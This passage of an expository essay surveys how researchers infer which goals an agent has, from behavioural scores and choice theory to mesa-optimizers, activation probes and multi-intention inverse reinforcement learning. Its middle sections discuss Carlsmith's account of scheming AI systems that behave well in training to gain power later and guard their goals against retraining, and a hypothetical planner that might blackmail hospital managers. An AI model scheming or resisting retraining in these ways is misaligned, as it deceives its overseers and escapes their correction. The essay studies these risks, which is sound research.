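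MacDermott and colleagues also found that a narrower goal can predict a policy better than the reward function the policy was computed to maximize. They calculated the best policies for a windy 4 × 10 grid with a cliff along the top and a goal region of one to four squares. The larger the region, the lower the policy's score for its true reward function, because more policies would have done well. When they searched for the utility function that fitted best, its score stayed high. The policy always went to the nearest goal squares, so it looked as if those squares were its only goal.

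The choice of what to score matters even more for a language model. If utility may depend on the agent's own actions, every deterministic policy can get the highest possible score, for the same reason that any behaviour fits some utility function. MacDermott and colleagues therefore say that scoring a language model on the text it produces would reveal little, and they score outcomes in the world instead. They also recommend counting the instruction as part of the outcome. If a booking agent sends one customer to Paris and another to Rome, the goal "the customer goes where the customer asked" predicts both bookings, while a preference for either city does not.

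The score also applies only to the situations where the observer measured it. Two almost identical policies can get very different scores if a different first move leads them to spend their time in different parts of the environment. A high score for the coin on CoinRun's training levels would not have shown how the agent would behave on levels where the coin had moved.

### An empty maze, a black hole and a tennis match

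Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, and they use several examples to criticise MacDermott's score.

Rajcic and Søgaard suggest that if the cheese is removed from the maze, every strategy is equally good at getting it. Wandering at random then looks the same as pursuing the cheese, so any agent would be goal-directed towards anything it can't influence. MacDermott and colleagues' score doesn't have this consequence. When no action affects the utility, the only predicting policy is uniform guessing, so every mouse scores 0. Rajcic and Søgaard concede this in a footnote, but add that 0 is also the highest score available in that maze, so all behaviours are equally goal-directed. The scores should be equal, because nobody could find out from a maze without cheese whether a mouse likes cheese.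 As MacDermott and colleagues tell readers, a score of 0 means that the maze provides no evidence either way.

Rajcic and Søgaard next replace the cheese with a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it moves. They think the verdict here depends on how the observer formalizes the situation. But if utility depends only on where the mouse ends up, both moves have the same expected utility, and the score is again 0. An observer could get a different score by assigning utility to a quick arrival or a particular route, but that would be a different goal, so this example doesn't refute the measure either.

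The measure deals less well with their complaint that it conflates having a goal with being able to reach it. The mouse that finds the cheese 80% of the time may be only mildly interested, or it may be very hungry and have a poor sense of smell, but it scores 0.19 either way. Rajcic and Søgaard mention a method that could help, which tests what an agent can do and then compares its behaviour with the best that those abilities allow.

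Their strongest objection is about how finely to specify a goal. A tennis player may want to win the match, or to win it in under a certain number of minutes. The mouse may want this piece of cheese or any piece, to eat now or to keep for later, and an observer can keep adding conditions indefinitely. Adding a condition leaves the score unchanged if it doesn't affect which action is best. If it does, testers can separate the two goals, for instance by offering the mouse a different cheese. But they can't test every possible condition, and the windy grid showed that a goal with extra conditions can score better than the one a policy was built for. The objection therefore stands, though Dennett could accept it, since on his view there is no hidden fact about which of two equally predictive descriptions is the real one.

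Rajcic and Søgaard also put a second mouse in the maze. If each mouse watches the other, one may move away from the cheese as a bluff, so working out either mouse's best move requires a model of its rival. The methods that handle such cases need exponentially more computation as the number of decisions grows. This problem doesn't arise for a CoinRun agent, which plays alone, but it does for a language-model agent that negotiates with people or other agents.

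They conclude that such a score reveals a relation between a system and the framework an observer uses to model it. This is true in that the observer chooses which outcomes to score and which goals to compare. Once those choices are fixed, however, whether one goal predicts the agent better than another is a matter of fact, and two laboratories that make the same choices should get the same result.

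### Inferring goals and beliefs together

Both calculations make an assumption about what the agent believes, which an observer of a real agent often doesn't know. Orseau and colleagues worked out the best moves for each balloon from a complete map of the maze, and so assumed that the object knew the map. Their general theory allows an agent to have an imperfect model of its surroundings, but then the observer has to infer that model as well.

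Levine gives the example of a drone that wants to deliver a pizza but sets it down in traffic because its map labels a highway as the delivery address. A drone with a correct map that wanted to cause a crash might do the same. An observer who knows either the drone's beliefs or its goal can infer the other from its action, but the action alone isn't enough to infer either. A false statement from a language model is ambiguous in the same way. The model may believe it and be trying to inform, or disbelieve it and be trying to mislead, so researchers testing a deception detector have to establish what the model believes before labelling anything a lie.

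On a second possible reading of the CoinRun result, the agent wants the coin but believes that coins are always at the end of the level, as they were throughout its training. It would then run past a coin that it did not recognise, even if the coin was visible. The agent's behaviour at the end of the level should distinguish the two readings. An agent that wanted the coin and could learn from disappointment would turn back and search. In the recordings that Shah and colleagues published, time runs out instead, which is evidence against the mistaken-belief reading unless no experience can change the belief. But an agent with such a fixed belief would behave just like one that wants to reach the end, so on Dennett's view there is no further fact on which the two descriptions differ.

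The question "Which goal?" therefore has an answer to the extent that one attribution, a goal together with the beliefs that go with it, predicts behaviour clearly better than its rivals. If the cheese and the mat are placed independently, a mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69 for the cheese and 0 for the mat, so "the cheese" is a fully satisfactory answer. Another mouse, which goes to both when they are together and chooses the cheese 60% of the time when they are apart, scores 0.19 for the cheese and 0.08 for the mat. After a hundred choices, this mouse's moves will typically be about 60,000 times as probable if its goal is the cheese as if its goal is the mat. An observer can then be practically certain that the cheese is the better predictor of the two, but it is still a poor one. A utility function that values both, and the cheese only slightly more, scores close to 0.36,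 but it was not among the candidates compared.

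## A goal as a component inside the system

So far the observer has only watched what the mouse does. On a rival view, a system has a goal if something inside it represents an objective and the system uses that representation to search or plan. Whether a mouse wants the cheese or the mat then depends on the mouse's brain, so the question can have an answer even if the cheese is always on the mat.

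### An objective that guides a search

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) calls a system an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or policies for those that score high on an objective function "explicitly represented within the system". TreeQN, a neural-network agent with a built-in search through possible futures, fits this definition. A bottle cap reliably keeps water in the bottle, but it is not an optimizer because it compares no alternatives. The only search took place when a person designed it.

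"Risks from Learned Optimization" is mainly about optimizers that nobody designed. A training algorithm searches for a network that does well on the base objective, which for an agent is usually the total reward. The network it finds may itself search through plans and pick those that score best on its own objective, called the mesa-objective. Programmers write the base objective, but the mesa-objective is whatever happened to produce good performance in training.

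In their example, an agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching a door, in mazes where every door is red. An objective that gives 1 for reaching anything red fits the training equally well. Suppose the agent plans by predicting where each route ends and scoring the result. Some part of the network must do the scoring, and it may respond to doors, to redness or to some combination. Researchers who could read that part would know what the agent would do in a maze with blue doors and red objects that aren't doors, even before building it.

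An objective inferred from behaviour alone, even perfectly, is what Hubinger and colleagues call the behavioural objective. Every system has one, though a bottle cap's may be as trivial as "behave like a bottle cap". The two approaches therefore give different answers for some systems. Orseau and colleagues counted AlphaGo's policy network as clearly having a goal, but if that network only reacts to the board, it is not an optimizer and has no mesa-objective.

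In a footnote, Hubinger and colleagues assume that a system that searches will have a coherent objective, but they say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for having one.

### Clean and messy goals

In the section *"Clean" vs. "messy" goal-directedness* of his report *Scheming AIs* (2023), the AI safety researcher Joe Carlsmith describes a picture of an AI system with a "goal slot" and a "goal-pursuing engine". The slot holds the system's goal, and the engine is everything the system uses to pursue it, such as its model of the world and its ability to plan. If goal-directedness is clean, the two are separate, so training could change what is in the slot and the system would immediately use the same engine to pursue the new goal. The answer to "Which goal does the system pursue?" is then simply whatever is in the slot.

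If goal-directedness is messy, it arises from a mix of heuristics, impulses and desires that different situations set off, and it is hard to say which parts are final goals, which are means to them, and which are skills or beliefs. Carlsmith thinks messiness is a matter of degree and suspects that people are somewhere in the middle. A person can work out how to do an unfamiliar task, which suggests an engine that can serve many goals. But someone may not want a cookie until they walk past the jar, and a bond trader may do better on instinct than by reasoning out every trade, though the same instincts would fail with cryptocurrency.

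Carlsmith also imagines two equally able applicants for a job on a factory farm. Bob loves animals and wants to give his wages to animal charities, while Fred is indifferent to animals and enjoys the work for its own sake. Fred will probably do the job better, because Bob will be less forceful when he pushes animals into cages and his horror will distract him. Bob's compassion is part of what he values, but it also affects what he is able to do, so nobody could replace his goal without changing his abilities.

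How clean a system is also affects how long a test result remains valid. *The goal guarding hypothesis*, another section of Carlsmith's report, examines the idea that once the slot holds a goal that earns high reward, further training will leave that goal unchanged and improve only the engine. This idea is most plausible if the goal and the engine are separable. In a messier system, training meant to improve skills could also change the goal, so researchers would have to repeat a decorrelation test after each round.

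### The case against goal realism

*Scheming AIs* is about systems that might behave well in training only to gain power later. One argument for expecting such systems is that a great many goals would give a system a reason to scheme, while a system that earns high reward without scheming needs a fairly specific goal, so training is more likely to produce a schemer. Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope reject this counting argument in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024). They point out that the same reasoning would predict that neural networks fail on new examples. Far more functions fit the training examples and fail elsewhere than fit them and generalize, yet networks usually generalize.

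A defender could reply that counting works for goals but not for behaviour, because goals explain behaviour. Belrose and Pope call the view that goals are explanatorily fundamental "goal realism". They prefer "goal reductionism", which is close to Dennett's position. On this view, a system learns heuristics that different contexts activate, and people may or may not choose to summarise the resulting behaviour as pursuing a goal. Belrose later described the attack on goal realism as "an argument in the alternative", needed only if counting is otherwise sound. The attack matters more here because it would undermine the idea that researchers can settle which goal an agent has by looking inside it.

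Belrose and Pope argue that training is unlikely to produce a goal slot because one would be inefficient. They quote Beren Millidge, who points out that a system able to serve any goal must keep information that is useless for its present goal, and cannot take shortcuts that work only for that goal. They add that engineers generally get better results by training a whole network for a task than by assembling it from separately trained modules.

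A critic of the essay replied that a system trained as a whole can still develop separate parts, since evolution selected whole organisms and organisms are very modular. How inefficient a slot is also depends on the work. Carlsmith thinks that the need for speed in a narrow range of situations favours local heuristics, while a wide variety of tasks and obstacles favours explicit reasoning about means and ends. The inefficiency of a slot is also an argument only against clean goals. An agent whose goal is spread through its skills and habits would still have a goal, but researchers could not read it off a single component.

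### The hospital planner

According to Belrose and Pope, a system with an explicit objective inside it doesn't necessarily pursue that objective overall. They imagine a hospital planning system that uses a language model to generate N plans for an operation, uses a classifier to estimate each plan's chance of leading to a malpractice lawsuit, and picks the plan with the lowest estimate. The system's choices depend on N and on which plans the language model tends to generate, as well as on the classifier's estimates, so "avoid lawsuits" doesn't fully describe its goal.

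Suppose, for example, that 90% of proposals are ordinary plans with an estimated risk of 2%, and almost all the rest are cautious plans with an estimated risk of 1%. One proposal in a million is to keep cleaning the operating room and never operate, which the classifier rates at 0.1% because it has learned to associate cleaning with safety. The planner picks an ordinary plan only if all N proposals are ordinary, which has probability 0.9^N. It picks the cleaning plan if at least one proposal is that plan, which has probability 1 − 0.999999^N.

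| Proposals (N) | Ordinary plan | Cautious plan | Endless cleaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 10% | 0.0001% |
| 10 | 35% | 65% | 0.001% |
| 100 | 0.003% | 99.99% | 0.01% |
| 10 million | 0% | 0.005% | 99.995% |

With one proposal, the classifier has no influence. With a hundred, the planner is sensible and cautious, and with ten million, it stops treating patients. The objective inside the planner is the same in every case. Belrose and Pope compare the classifier's effect to a Bayesian update, in which the language model supplies the starting probabilities and the classifier's scores shift them.

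Belrose and Pope also doubt that a larger N would lead to dangerous plans, such as blackmailing the hospital's managers into cancelling all surgery. The classifier learned which features distinguished safe plans from risky ones in past records, so it gives its most extreme scores to plans full of those features. A plan to blackmail the managers would score better if it replaced the blackmail with more cleaning and checking. They grant that a real network is unlikely to search by drawing plans at random, but they think any search guided by an internal score would work in much the same way.

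The planner is a good counterexample to the assumption in Hubinger and colleagues' footnote, since it searches with an explicit objective but does not coherently pursue what that objective is supposed to stand for. This does not show that the planner has no goal. With ten million proposals, it is extremely good at getting a low score from the classifier, and anyone who described its goal as getting a low score would have predicted the cleaning. The mistake was to call the score "lawsuit risk". The essay's critic similarly took the example to show that an internal symbol for a goal need not correspond neatly to anything in the outside world, though the critic expected training to make the two roughly correspond.

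The planner has a goal slot. The hospital could replace the classifier with one that estimates cost, and the same language model would then help save money. When there is only one proposal, though, the slot doesn't affect which plan is chosen. A researcher who finds an objective inside a system therefore also has to show that it affects what the system does.

### Flies or black dots

Belrose and Pope's remaining argument is that no goal has perfectly precise content. Their example comes from the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who asked what a frog is snapping at when it snaps at a fly. Where most black dots in the air are flies, a frog that aims at dots catches as many flies as one that aims at flies, so natural selection cannot favour one over the other. Fodor was sure there was a fact about which the frog aims at, and he attacked the theory of natural selection for failing to account for it.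 Belrose and Pope follow the philosopher Alex Rosenberg in denying that any such fact exists. They hold that representations are always fuzzy because people abstract them from regularities in behaviour.

This shows at most that the frog's goal is vague. On both readings, the frog is not after water lilies. A tester could narrow the goal down further by dangling a black bead. If the frog snapped at the bead as readily as at a fly, "small dark moving things" would describe its goal better than "flies" does. There might still be no answer to whether it was after dots or edible dots, so it would make sense to ask which goal the frog has only up to a certain level of detail.

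Belrose and Pope think this vagueness is harmless, because selection and training need only produce systems that behave well in the situations they are likely to meet. But researchers run decorrelation tests to learn about situations that training did not cover, and there the difference between flies and dots can affect what a frog swallows, even if it may not matter in the frog's own pond. Belrose and Pope acknowledge that an AI system's training data may contain contradictory patterns of goal-seeking, and they consider it a major open question which patterns become more influential in unfamiliar situations.

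Looking inside the system would not remove the vagueness. Rajcic and Søgaard describe a mouse that has learned to search for cheese but is only aware of searching for something yellow. They argue that its goal depends partly on its surroundings, so a complete record of its brain might not contain the goal. Similarly, an anatomist who found out exactly which patterns of light trigger the frog's tongue could predict what the frog would do with a bead, but might still be unable to say whether those patterns represent flies.

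### Where the two views disagree

A goal can be a real part of a system without being more fundamental than the other parts. Carlsmith relies on this weaker claim in his response to Belrose and Pope's essay. In his example, he buys a flight to New York because he wants to go there, and he represents both that goal and how the flight will help him achieve it. He worries that goal reductionism leaves this out of the explanation. The essay's critic added that goals could be reduced to mechanisms inside a system just as well as to patterns in its behaviour, and thought the essay's overall point was probably mostly true of language models but false of humans.

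Belrose and Pope defend the reduction to behaviour in a footnote. They argue that an agent's goal cannot change without a change in its behaviour in some possible scenario, since a difference that never showed up anywhere would have no practical consequences. This includes scenarios that nobody has tested. An agent that plans to reach doors and an agent that plans to reach red things may behave identically in every maze that researchers have built, but they would behave differently in a maze with blue doors, so they have different goals on both views. Since nobody can build every possible maze, researchers can still use evidence from inside a network to answer a question that the observed behaviour leaves open.

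The two views differ only on systems that would behave alike in every possible situation, such as a planning agent and an impossibly large table listing all its moves. Hubinger and colleagues would call the planner an optimizer but not the table, though no decorrelation test could distinguish the two.

Carlsmith is far from certain that advanced AI systems have goals of the required kind. He lists confusions about goal-directedness among his top candidates for how thinking about AI alignment might be substantially misguided. When a network earns high reward and seems to pursue a goal, he recommends asking whether any type of goal on the list fits even roughly, as well as which type the network has.

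### Looking for goal-directedness in activations

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, tried to train a classifier to recognise goal-directedness. They started from two ways of generating a policy. One picks an action at random for each state, and the other draws a reward function at random and finds a policy that is best, or nearly best, for it. They define a policy's goal-directedness as

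G = P(policy, if generated from a reward function) ÷ P(policy, if generated at random)

A classifier trained on equal numbers of policies that did and did not come from a reward function estimates the probability c that a given policy did. By Bayes' rule, the goal-directedness score is G = c ÷ (1 − c), so a policy with c = 0.8 scores 4. Xu and Rivera tested this in 10,000 small artificial environments, each with ten states and four actions, where an agent could always choose to stay put. The classifier's most useful clue was whether the policy stayed put. Policies it rated as more goal-directed stayed put less often and tended to keep more states within reach.

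A variant of the measure uses sparse reward functions, which reward only a few states or moves. Policies that do well on these should be better at looking ahead. Xu and Rivera extended this idea to language models by analogy. They fine-tuned copies of Meta's LLaMA-2-7B on mathematical word problems. Some copies learned from every token (a word or part of a word) in a sequence, which stood in for dense reward, and others from only one token per sequence, which stood in for sparse reward. They then trained a classifier to distinguish the two groups by their activations, the intermediate numbers a network computes while processing text.

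The classifier also worked on models fine-tuned on a different set of mathematical problems. It rated the one-token models most likely to have had sparse training, the all-token models least likely, and the ten-token models in between, although its own training had included no ten-token models.

This is fair evidence that the classifier detected a lasting trace of how the models were trained, but weak evidence about goals. Training on one token per sequence gives a model much less information, so the classifier may have been detecting the amount of training signal. The paper also describes the chosen tokens as random, but the code it describes takes the last ones. Xu and Rivera call their metrics provisional and acknowledge that it is hard to establish which systems are goal-directed. They base their definition on the intentional stance, so although they look at activations, they don't test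 whether a model contains a representation of an objective. Even a perfect version of their classifier would detect that a model had a goal, but not which goal.

Rajcic and Søgaard object that methods like this start from examples of goal-directed systems, in the hope that a probe, a classifier that reads the network's internal state, will generalize from them. The probe therefore depends on its designers' opinions about which systems have goals, and without exact criteria nobody can properly check it on new systems. Different systems may also pursue the same goal through different mechanisms. This is less of a problem for copies of one language model, because they all start from the same weights.

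Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that networks do not encode goals directly. They trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two artificial classification tasks, and found that a probe given the raw weights did no better than chance at telling which task a network had learned. But a network's weights determine how it classifies every possible input. If the two groups of networks classify any inputs differently, that difference must be in the weights, and the probe missed it. If they classify everything alike, there was no difference in goals to find. It is also doubtful that networks like these have goals at all, since Hubinger and colleagues do not generally count classifiers as optimizers.

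Better evidence would come from changing a supposed representation of a goal and checking whether the agent then heads somewhere else. Researchers have done this with channels that track the cheese in a maze-solving network.

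## One goal, a mixture of goals, or a goal for each situation

Suppose researchers find two representations that steer the CoinRun agent, one of the coin and one of the end of the level. They could report that the agent has two goals, or that it has one goal that gives some value to each. To decide, they would need to find out how the two influences combine, and they would need a rule for counting goals. Without such a rule, any agent's goals could be described as one combined goal.

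### Any policy fits some utility function

For any deterministic policy, there is a utility function that gives 1 to a run in which every action is the one the policy would pick, and 0 to any other run. No policy can score higher, so an agent that follows this one maximizes the function. If the policy is random, the function can give 1 to every run in which each action is one the policy might take, so even an agent that presses keys at random maximizes a utility function.

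A less contrived version of the trick turns two goals into one. Suppose an agent wants the coin on levels with a desert background and the end of the level everywhere else. Let D be 1 on desert levels and 0 on the others. Then the agent maximizes

U = D × U(coin) + (1 − D) × U(end)

on every level, and U is a single utility function with a switch in it.

Perfectly ordinary goals can also look as if they contain a switch. One of the examples in *Goal Misgeneralization* is a grid world with apples, shields and monsters. Apples earn reward and shields earn none, but shields are useful against monsters. The intended agent prefers shields to apples only when monsters are present. This sounds like one goal for dangerous moments and another for safe ones, yet it follows from the single goal of eating apples without coming to harm. (Agents that trained in episodes of 25 steps almost always had monsters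 around, so "always prefer shields" would have served them just as well.)

"The agent has one goal" therefore rules nothing out unless the observer limits which goals to allow. The observer can fix the list in advance, as Orseau and colleagues did when they allowed only the four balloons, or require that the goal be simple and predict new cases. A utility function that records what the agent did on each of a hundred levels fits all hundred perfectly but doesn't predict what it will do on the next one. The desert function is short and predicts what the agent will do on any new level whose background the observer can see. If it then fails on new desert levels, the observer was wrong about the agent, which could never happen if the observer were free to rewrite the function after every run.

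### How many goals explain any set of choices?

Economists have calculated how much worse the problem gets when several goals are allowed. *Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales* (Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler, 2002) considers a person who picks one option from every possible menu drawn from a set of N options. A person with one goal has one ranking of the options and always picks the highest-ranked one on the menu. A single ranking can explain the choices only if they satisfy independence of irrelevant alternatives, which means that a person who picks an option from a menu still picks it when other options are removed from the menu.

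A diner in a story by the decision theorists R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa breaks this condition. He orders chicken when the menu offers steak and chicken, but steak when the menu also offers frog's legs. Two rankings explain his choices, one for menus with frog's legs and one for menus without.

Kalai and colleagues let a person have several rankings and require only that each choice be the top option on its menu in at least one of them. They prove that N − 1 rankings are always enough for N options. To see why, suppose b is an option that the person does not pick from the full menu. Each other option gets a ranking that puts it first and b second. If the person picks something other than b, the ranking with that option at the top explains the choice. If the person picks b, the menu is not the full one, so it lacks some option x, and b is the top remaining option in the ranking that puts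 x first.

Suppose testers offer an agent a coin, a gem and the end of the level, in every combination of two or three. There are 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 24 possible patterns of choice. One ranking of the options is enough to explain six of these patterns, and two rankings are enough to explain any of the 24. With ten options there are 1,013 combinations of two or more, and nine rankings are enough to explain any choices from them, even random ones.

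A second theorem shows that as N grows, the share of choice patterns that fewer than N − 1 rankings can explain shrinks towards zero. Finding that two or three goals explain an agent's choices among many options would therefore be informative. For this reason, Kalai and colleagues look for the smallest number of rankings that works, and treat an explanation as less meaningful the more rankings it needs.

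The smallest number can still mislead in both directions, as two of the paper's examples show. In the first, a person chooses the most generous option unless it would ruin them, in which case they do what is best for themselves. If they can give nothing or a tenth of their income to charity, they give a tenth. If they can also give everything, which would ruin them, they give nothing. No single ranking explains both choices. In the second example, the person chooses the most generous option if it does enough good, and otherwise does what is best for themselves. This description also mentions two goals, but one ranking reproduces every choice. The options that do enough good come first, in order of generosity, followed by the rest in order of self-interest.

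Kalai and colleagues explain an agent's choices with a set of rankings, only one of which counts on any given menu. A person who always takes the second-largest slice of cake follows one simple rule, but explaining those choices this way requires log₂ N rankings for N slices, rounded up, so four for 16 slices. Explaining a voter who always picks the middle candidate on a left-right scale requires more than 40 rankings when there are 100 candidates. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a better explanation would be two opposed rankings that the voter tries to balance in every choice. Their method cannot find that explanation, so an agent that compromises between two goals can appear to have dozens.

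They also admit that the account of the diner is convincing partly because the rule for when to use each ranking is so simple, and not just because of the number of rankings. The economist Amartya Sen explains such cases with a single goal. Frog's legs on a menu may be a sign of a good kitchen, so a diner who just wants a good meal has reason to trust the steak.

All of an agent's goals might influence every choice. Ambrus and Rozen (2015), in *Rationalising Choice with Multi-self Models*, model people as collections of "selves" whose preferences combine into one decision. Even if a researcher knows exactly how the preferences combine, the theory is typically untestable unless something limits the number of selves. In a working-paper version, *Rationalizing Choice with Multi-Self Models* (2012), they showed that, under an extra assumption about scale, at most five "reasons" are generally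 needed for every "mistake". A researcher who claims that an agent acts on several goals should therefore fix the number of goals before looking at the test results, or show that the chosen number predicts new results.

### Four agents that take the coin in 60 levels out of 100

In a hypothetical test, an agent plays 100 levels, each with a fork. One branch leads straight to the end of the level, 20 steps away, and the other is a side passage to the coin. The run finishes when the agent reaches either the coin or the end. The side passage has a different length in each level, covering every odd number of steps from 1 to 199. Sixty of the levels, spread evenly over these lengths, have a desert background. The agent takes the coin in 60 levels and goes to the end in the other 40.

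It may be maximizing a weighted sum, U = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + …, with fixed weights. For example:

U = 160 × (coin taken) + 60 × (end reached) − (steps taken)

At the fork, going to the end is worth 60 − 20 = 40, and going to the coin is worth 160 − d, where d is the length of the passage. The agent takes the coin whenever d is less than 120, which is true in 60 levels. It passes up 40 coins, but it has the same goal in every level.

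Or it may have a mixture of goals. At the start of each run it draws one of two goals and keeps it until the run is over:

P(run) = 0.6 × P(run, if the goal is the coin) + 0.4 × P(run, if the goal is the end)

This agent takes 60 coins on average, though chance could easily make it 53 or 67.

With a context-conditional goal, a feature of the level settles the matter:

goal = coin if the background is desert, end otherwise

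There are 60 desert levels, so the agent takes 60 coins.

The goal may also change during a run. Suppose the agent always starts out wanting the coin, and at each step there is a small chance that it gives the coin up for good:

P(goal at the next step is the end, if the goal now is the coin) = 1/178

It reaches a coin at the end of a passage of d steps with probability (177/178)^d. Added up over the hundred levels, this also comes to 60 coins on average. (In a more general version, the agent could switch back as well.)

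The total of 60 cannot separate these agents, but other observations can.

| Model | Replaying one level | Lengthening the passage | Changing the background | Turning back inside the passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | Same result every time | Coin below 120 steps, end above | No effect | Never |
| Mixture by run | Coin in about 60% of replays | No effect | No effect | Never |
| Context-conditional goal | Same result every time | No effect | Changes the goal | Never |
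| Switching over time | Results vary | Coin in 99% of runs at 1 step, falling to 33% at 199 | No effect | In nearly every run that misses the coin |

Real agents sometimes make mistakes, which would blur the weighted-sum agent's sharp cut-off at 120 steps into a gradual decline, much like the switching agent's. We should still be able to tell them apart by where they turn back. After k steps in the passage, the coin is k steps nearer and the end is k steps further away, so the coin's advantage has grown by 2k. A noisy weighted-sum agent should turn back less often the closer it gets to the coin, whereas the switching agent is as likely to turn back one step short of the coin as it was at the fork.

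The background and the length of the passage also have to vary independently, as in a factorial design. If all the desert levels had short passages and all the others had long ones, a preference for deserts and a dislike of detours would explain the agent's behavior equally well.

Dennett measures a pattern by the bits that a description saves. Sending the hundred results one at a time takes 100 bits. Knowing only that the agent takes the coin 60% of the time reduces this to about 97. But if a cut-off in passage length accounts for every result, anyone who knows the lengths needs only the position of the cut-off. There are 101 possible positions, so sending it takes less than 7 bits, plus the bits needed to state the rule.

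A 60–40 mixture thus explains very little about individual runs. It may still be correct. Many trained networks output a probability for each action and a program then draws one, so an early draw could send otherwise identical runs in different directions. Alternatively, the observer may have missed the feature that determines the outcome. If the agent takes the coin in about 60% of replays of every level, no fixed feature of the levels could have predicted the results.

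### Inferring several intentions from behaviour

Neuroscientists have a similar problem with animals, which cannot tell us their goals. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning fits one reward function to everything an animal does. *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (Zhu, De La Crompe et al., 2023) assumes several "intentions", each with its own reward function, and treats the intention at any moment as hidden.

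Methods of this kind differ mostly in how they let the intention change. Some early ones sorted whole runs into groups and gave each group one reward function, which is the mixture by run. Dynamic inverse reinforcement learning uses a weighted sum of several goals, with weights that change smoothly over time. Zhu and colleagues model the animal as switching abruptly between intentions, with probabilities that depend only on its present intention.

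That leaves out memory. A mouse may give up on something because it has grown tired or has drunk enough, and both depend on what it did much earlier. Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker (2026), in *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model*, which they shorten to PRISM, use a small neural network that keeps a running summary of the mouse's path. At each step, the network gives a probability to every intention. The method then corrects these probabilities in the light of what the mouse did:

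P(intention, given the action) = P(intention) × P(action, if that intention) ÷ the sum of this product over all intentions

Suppose the network gives water a probability of 0.3 and home 0.7, and the mouse takes a turn that has a probability of 0.9 if it wants water and 0.1 if it wants to go home. The corrected probability of water is 0.27 ÷ (0.27 + 0.07), or about 79%. That step counts 79% towards the reward function for water and 21% towards the one for home. The method refits the reward functions and the network, recalculates the probabilities, and repeats until the results barely change.

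This procedure requires the number of intentions in advance. Zhu and colleagues set it by hand and regard that as an advantage, because researchers can choose the level of detail that interests them. Some Bayesian methods infer the number from the data, but Zhu and colleagues say these methods tend to produce redundant intentions and switch rapidly between them.

The usual test case is a recording of ten thirsty mice that spent seven hours in a dark labyrinth with 127 junctions and end points. Water was available at one end point, at most once every 90 seconds. Sheng and colleagues cut the recordings into 238 stretches of 500 steps, fitted PRISM to four-fifths of them at a time and predicted the rest. With three intentions, its average log-likelihood per step was −0.65, against −0.73 for SWIRL, an earlier method that uses only a fixed stretch of recent history. PRISM therefore typically gave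 the mouse's actual move a probability of about 52%, compared with 48% for SWIRL.

One of the three reward functions leads the mice from the entrance to the water, another leads them back to the entrance, and Sheng and colleagues call the third exploration. They stop at three because the task has two obvious events, drinking and going home, and because they see the improvement levelling off from the fourth intention. Using three also allows a direct comparison with SWIRL. Their appendix reports results for other numbers, both for the mice and for a robot arm that people steered by remote control.

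| Number of intentions | Mice: log-likelihood per step | Mice: typical probability of the actual move | Robot arm: log-likelihood per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.87 | 42% | −2.52 |
| 2 | −0.76 | 47% | −1.81 |
| 3 | −0.65 | 52% | −1.43 |
| 4 | −0.59 | 56% | −1.17 |
| 5 | −0.55 | 58% | −0.97 |
| 6 | −0.52 | 59% | −0.82 |

The gains for the mice get smaller after three intentions, but they don't stop. The gains for the robot arm show no sign of levelling off, and Sheng and colleagues chose four intentions because adding more produced stretches too short to name. They write that intentions beyond the "true number of behavioral modes" only break runs into fragments. That may be so, but the prediction scores don't show what that number is. The scores come from runs that weren't used to fit the model, so the fifth and sixth intentions must have captured something real about the mice, though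 not necessarily a goal. A habit of turning the same way at certain junctions would also improve predictions if it had its own reward function.

### Why a better fit does not prove several goals

The robot arm is the clearest example of the difficulty. PRISM divided its movements into approaching or leaving an object, grasping it, carrying it and idling, but someone who picks up a cup to move it goes through all these phases with one goal. Sheng and colleagues take their results to suggest that "discrete goal switching is present in both biological and artificial agents". However, people were steering the arm, and the paper's other artificial agent was a simulation that Sheng and colleagues had programmed to switch goals.

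The mice could also have a single goal. A mouse that wanted only to drink as often as possible might still leave an empty spout and return when the 90 seconds were up, because it would have no reason to wait there. A model with one reward function over the 127 locations cannot represent this, because the best move from the same location differs before and after the water comes back. The model's poor score of −0.87 may therefore be evidence that the mice have a memory rather than several goals. To test this, researchers could add the time since the last drink to the one-goal model and see how much of the gap remains.

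Some of the neatness also comes from the method. For the mice, Sheng and colleagues added penalties for changing intention quickly, so the long, tidy stretches in their results are partly a product of the fitting. The exploration map has no dominant target, and its preferred moves are less decisive than those in the water and home maps, so it may only reflect behavior that those two maps don't explain.

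A method's higher score may not come from how it handles intentions. Zhu and colleagues compared their method with dynamic inverse reinforcement learning and concluded that abrupt switches describe animals better than smooth drift. But in a simulated grid world, their method also did better when both methods were limited to one intention and so could not switch. They attribute this to a better procedure for calculating the reward function. PRISM uses the same procedure, so part of its lead over SWIRL may come from that procedure too.

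Simulations let researchers compare inferred goals with the true ones. Sheng and colleagues programmed an agent to head for one corner of a 5 × 5 grid and to turn back with a probability that rose by 15 percentage points each time it hit a barrier, up to 90%. PRISM predicted the agent's moves best and tracked the build-up of frustration. They also say that it recovered both reward functions most accurately, but their table shows this for only one of them. On the agent's original goal, an ordinary single-intention method had an average error of 2.06, against 2.40 for PRISM. PRISM was clearly better on the goal of turning back, with an error of 5.60 against 6.74. So even when an agent really does switch between two goals, the method that best predicts its moves may not give the best account of each goal.

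### Chasing two prey at once

A mouse at a maze junction has to go one way or the other, but an animal on open ground can go in between, so the assumption that it has one intention at a time looks much weaker there. In *Neural basis of compositional control* (*Nature*, 2026), Chericoni, Fine and colleagues had people use a joystick to chase fleeing squares on a screen. In most trials the squares differed in speed and point value. Each trial ended with a capture or after 20 seconds. The participants were 50 healthy people and 19 epilepsy patients who had electrodes in their brains for medical reasons.

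Chericoni and colleagues assumed that a player has a separate way of steering towards each of two prey, and that the joystick movement is a blend:

movement = w × (movement towards the first prey) + (1 − w) × (movement towards the second)

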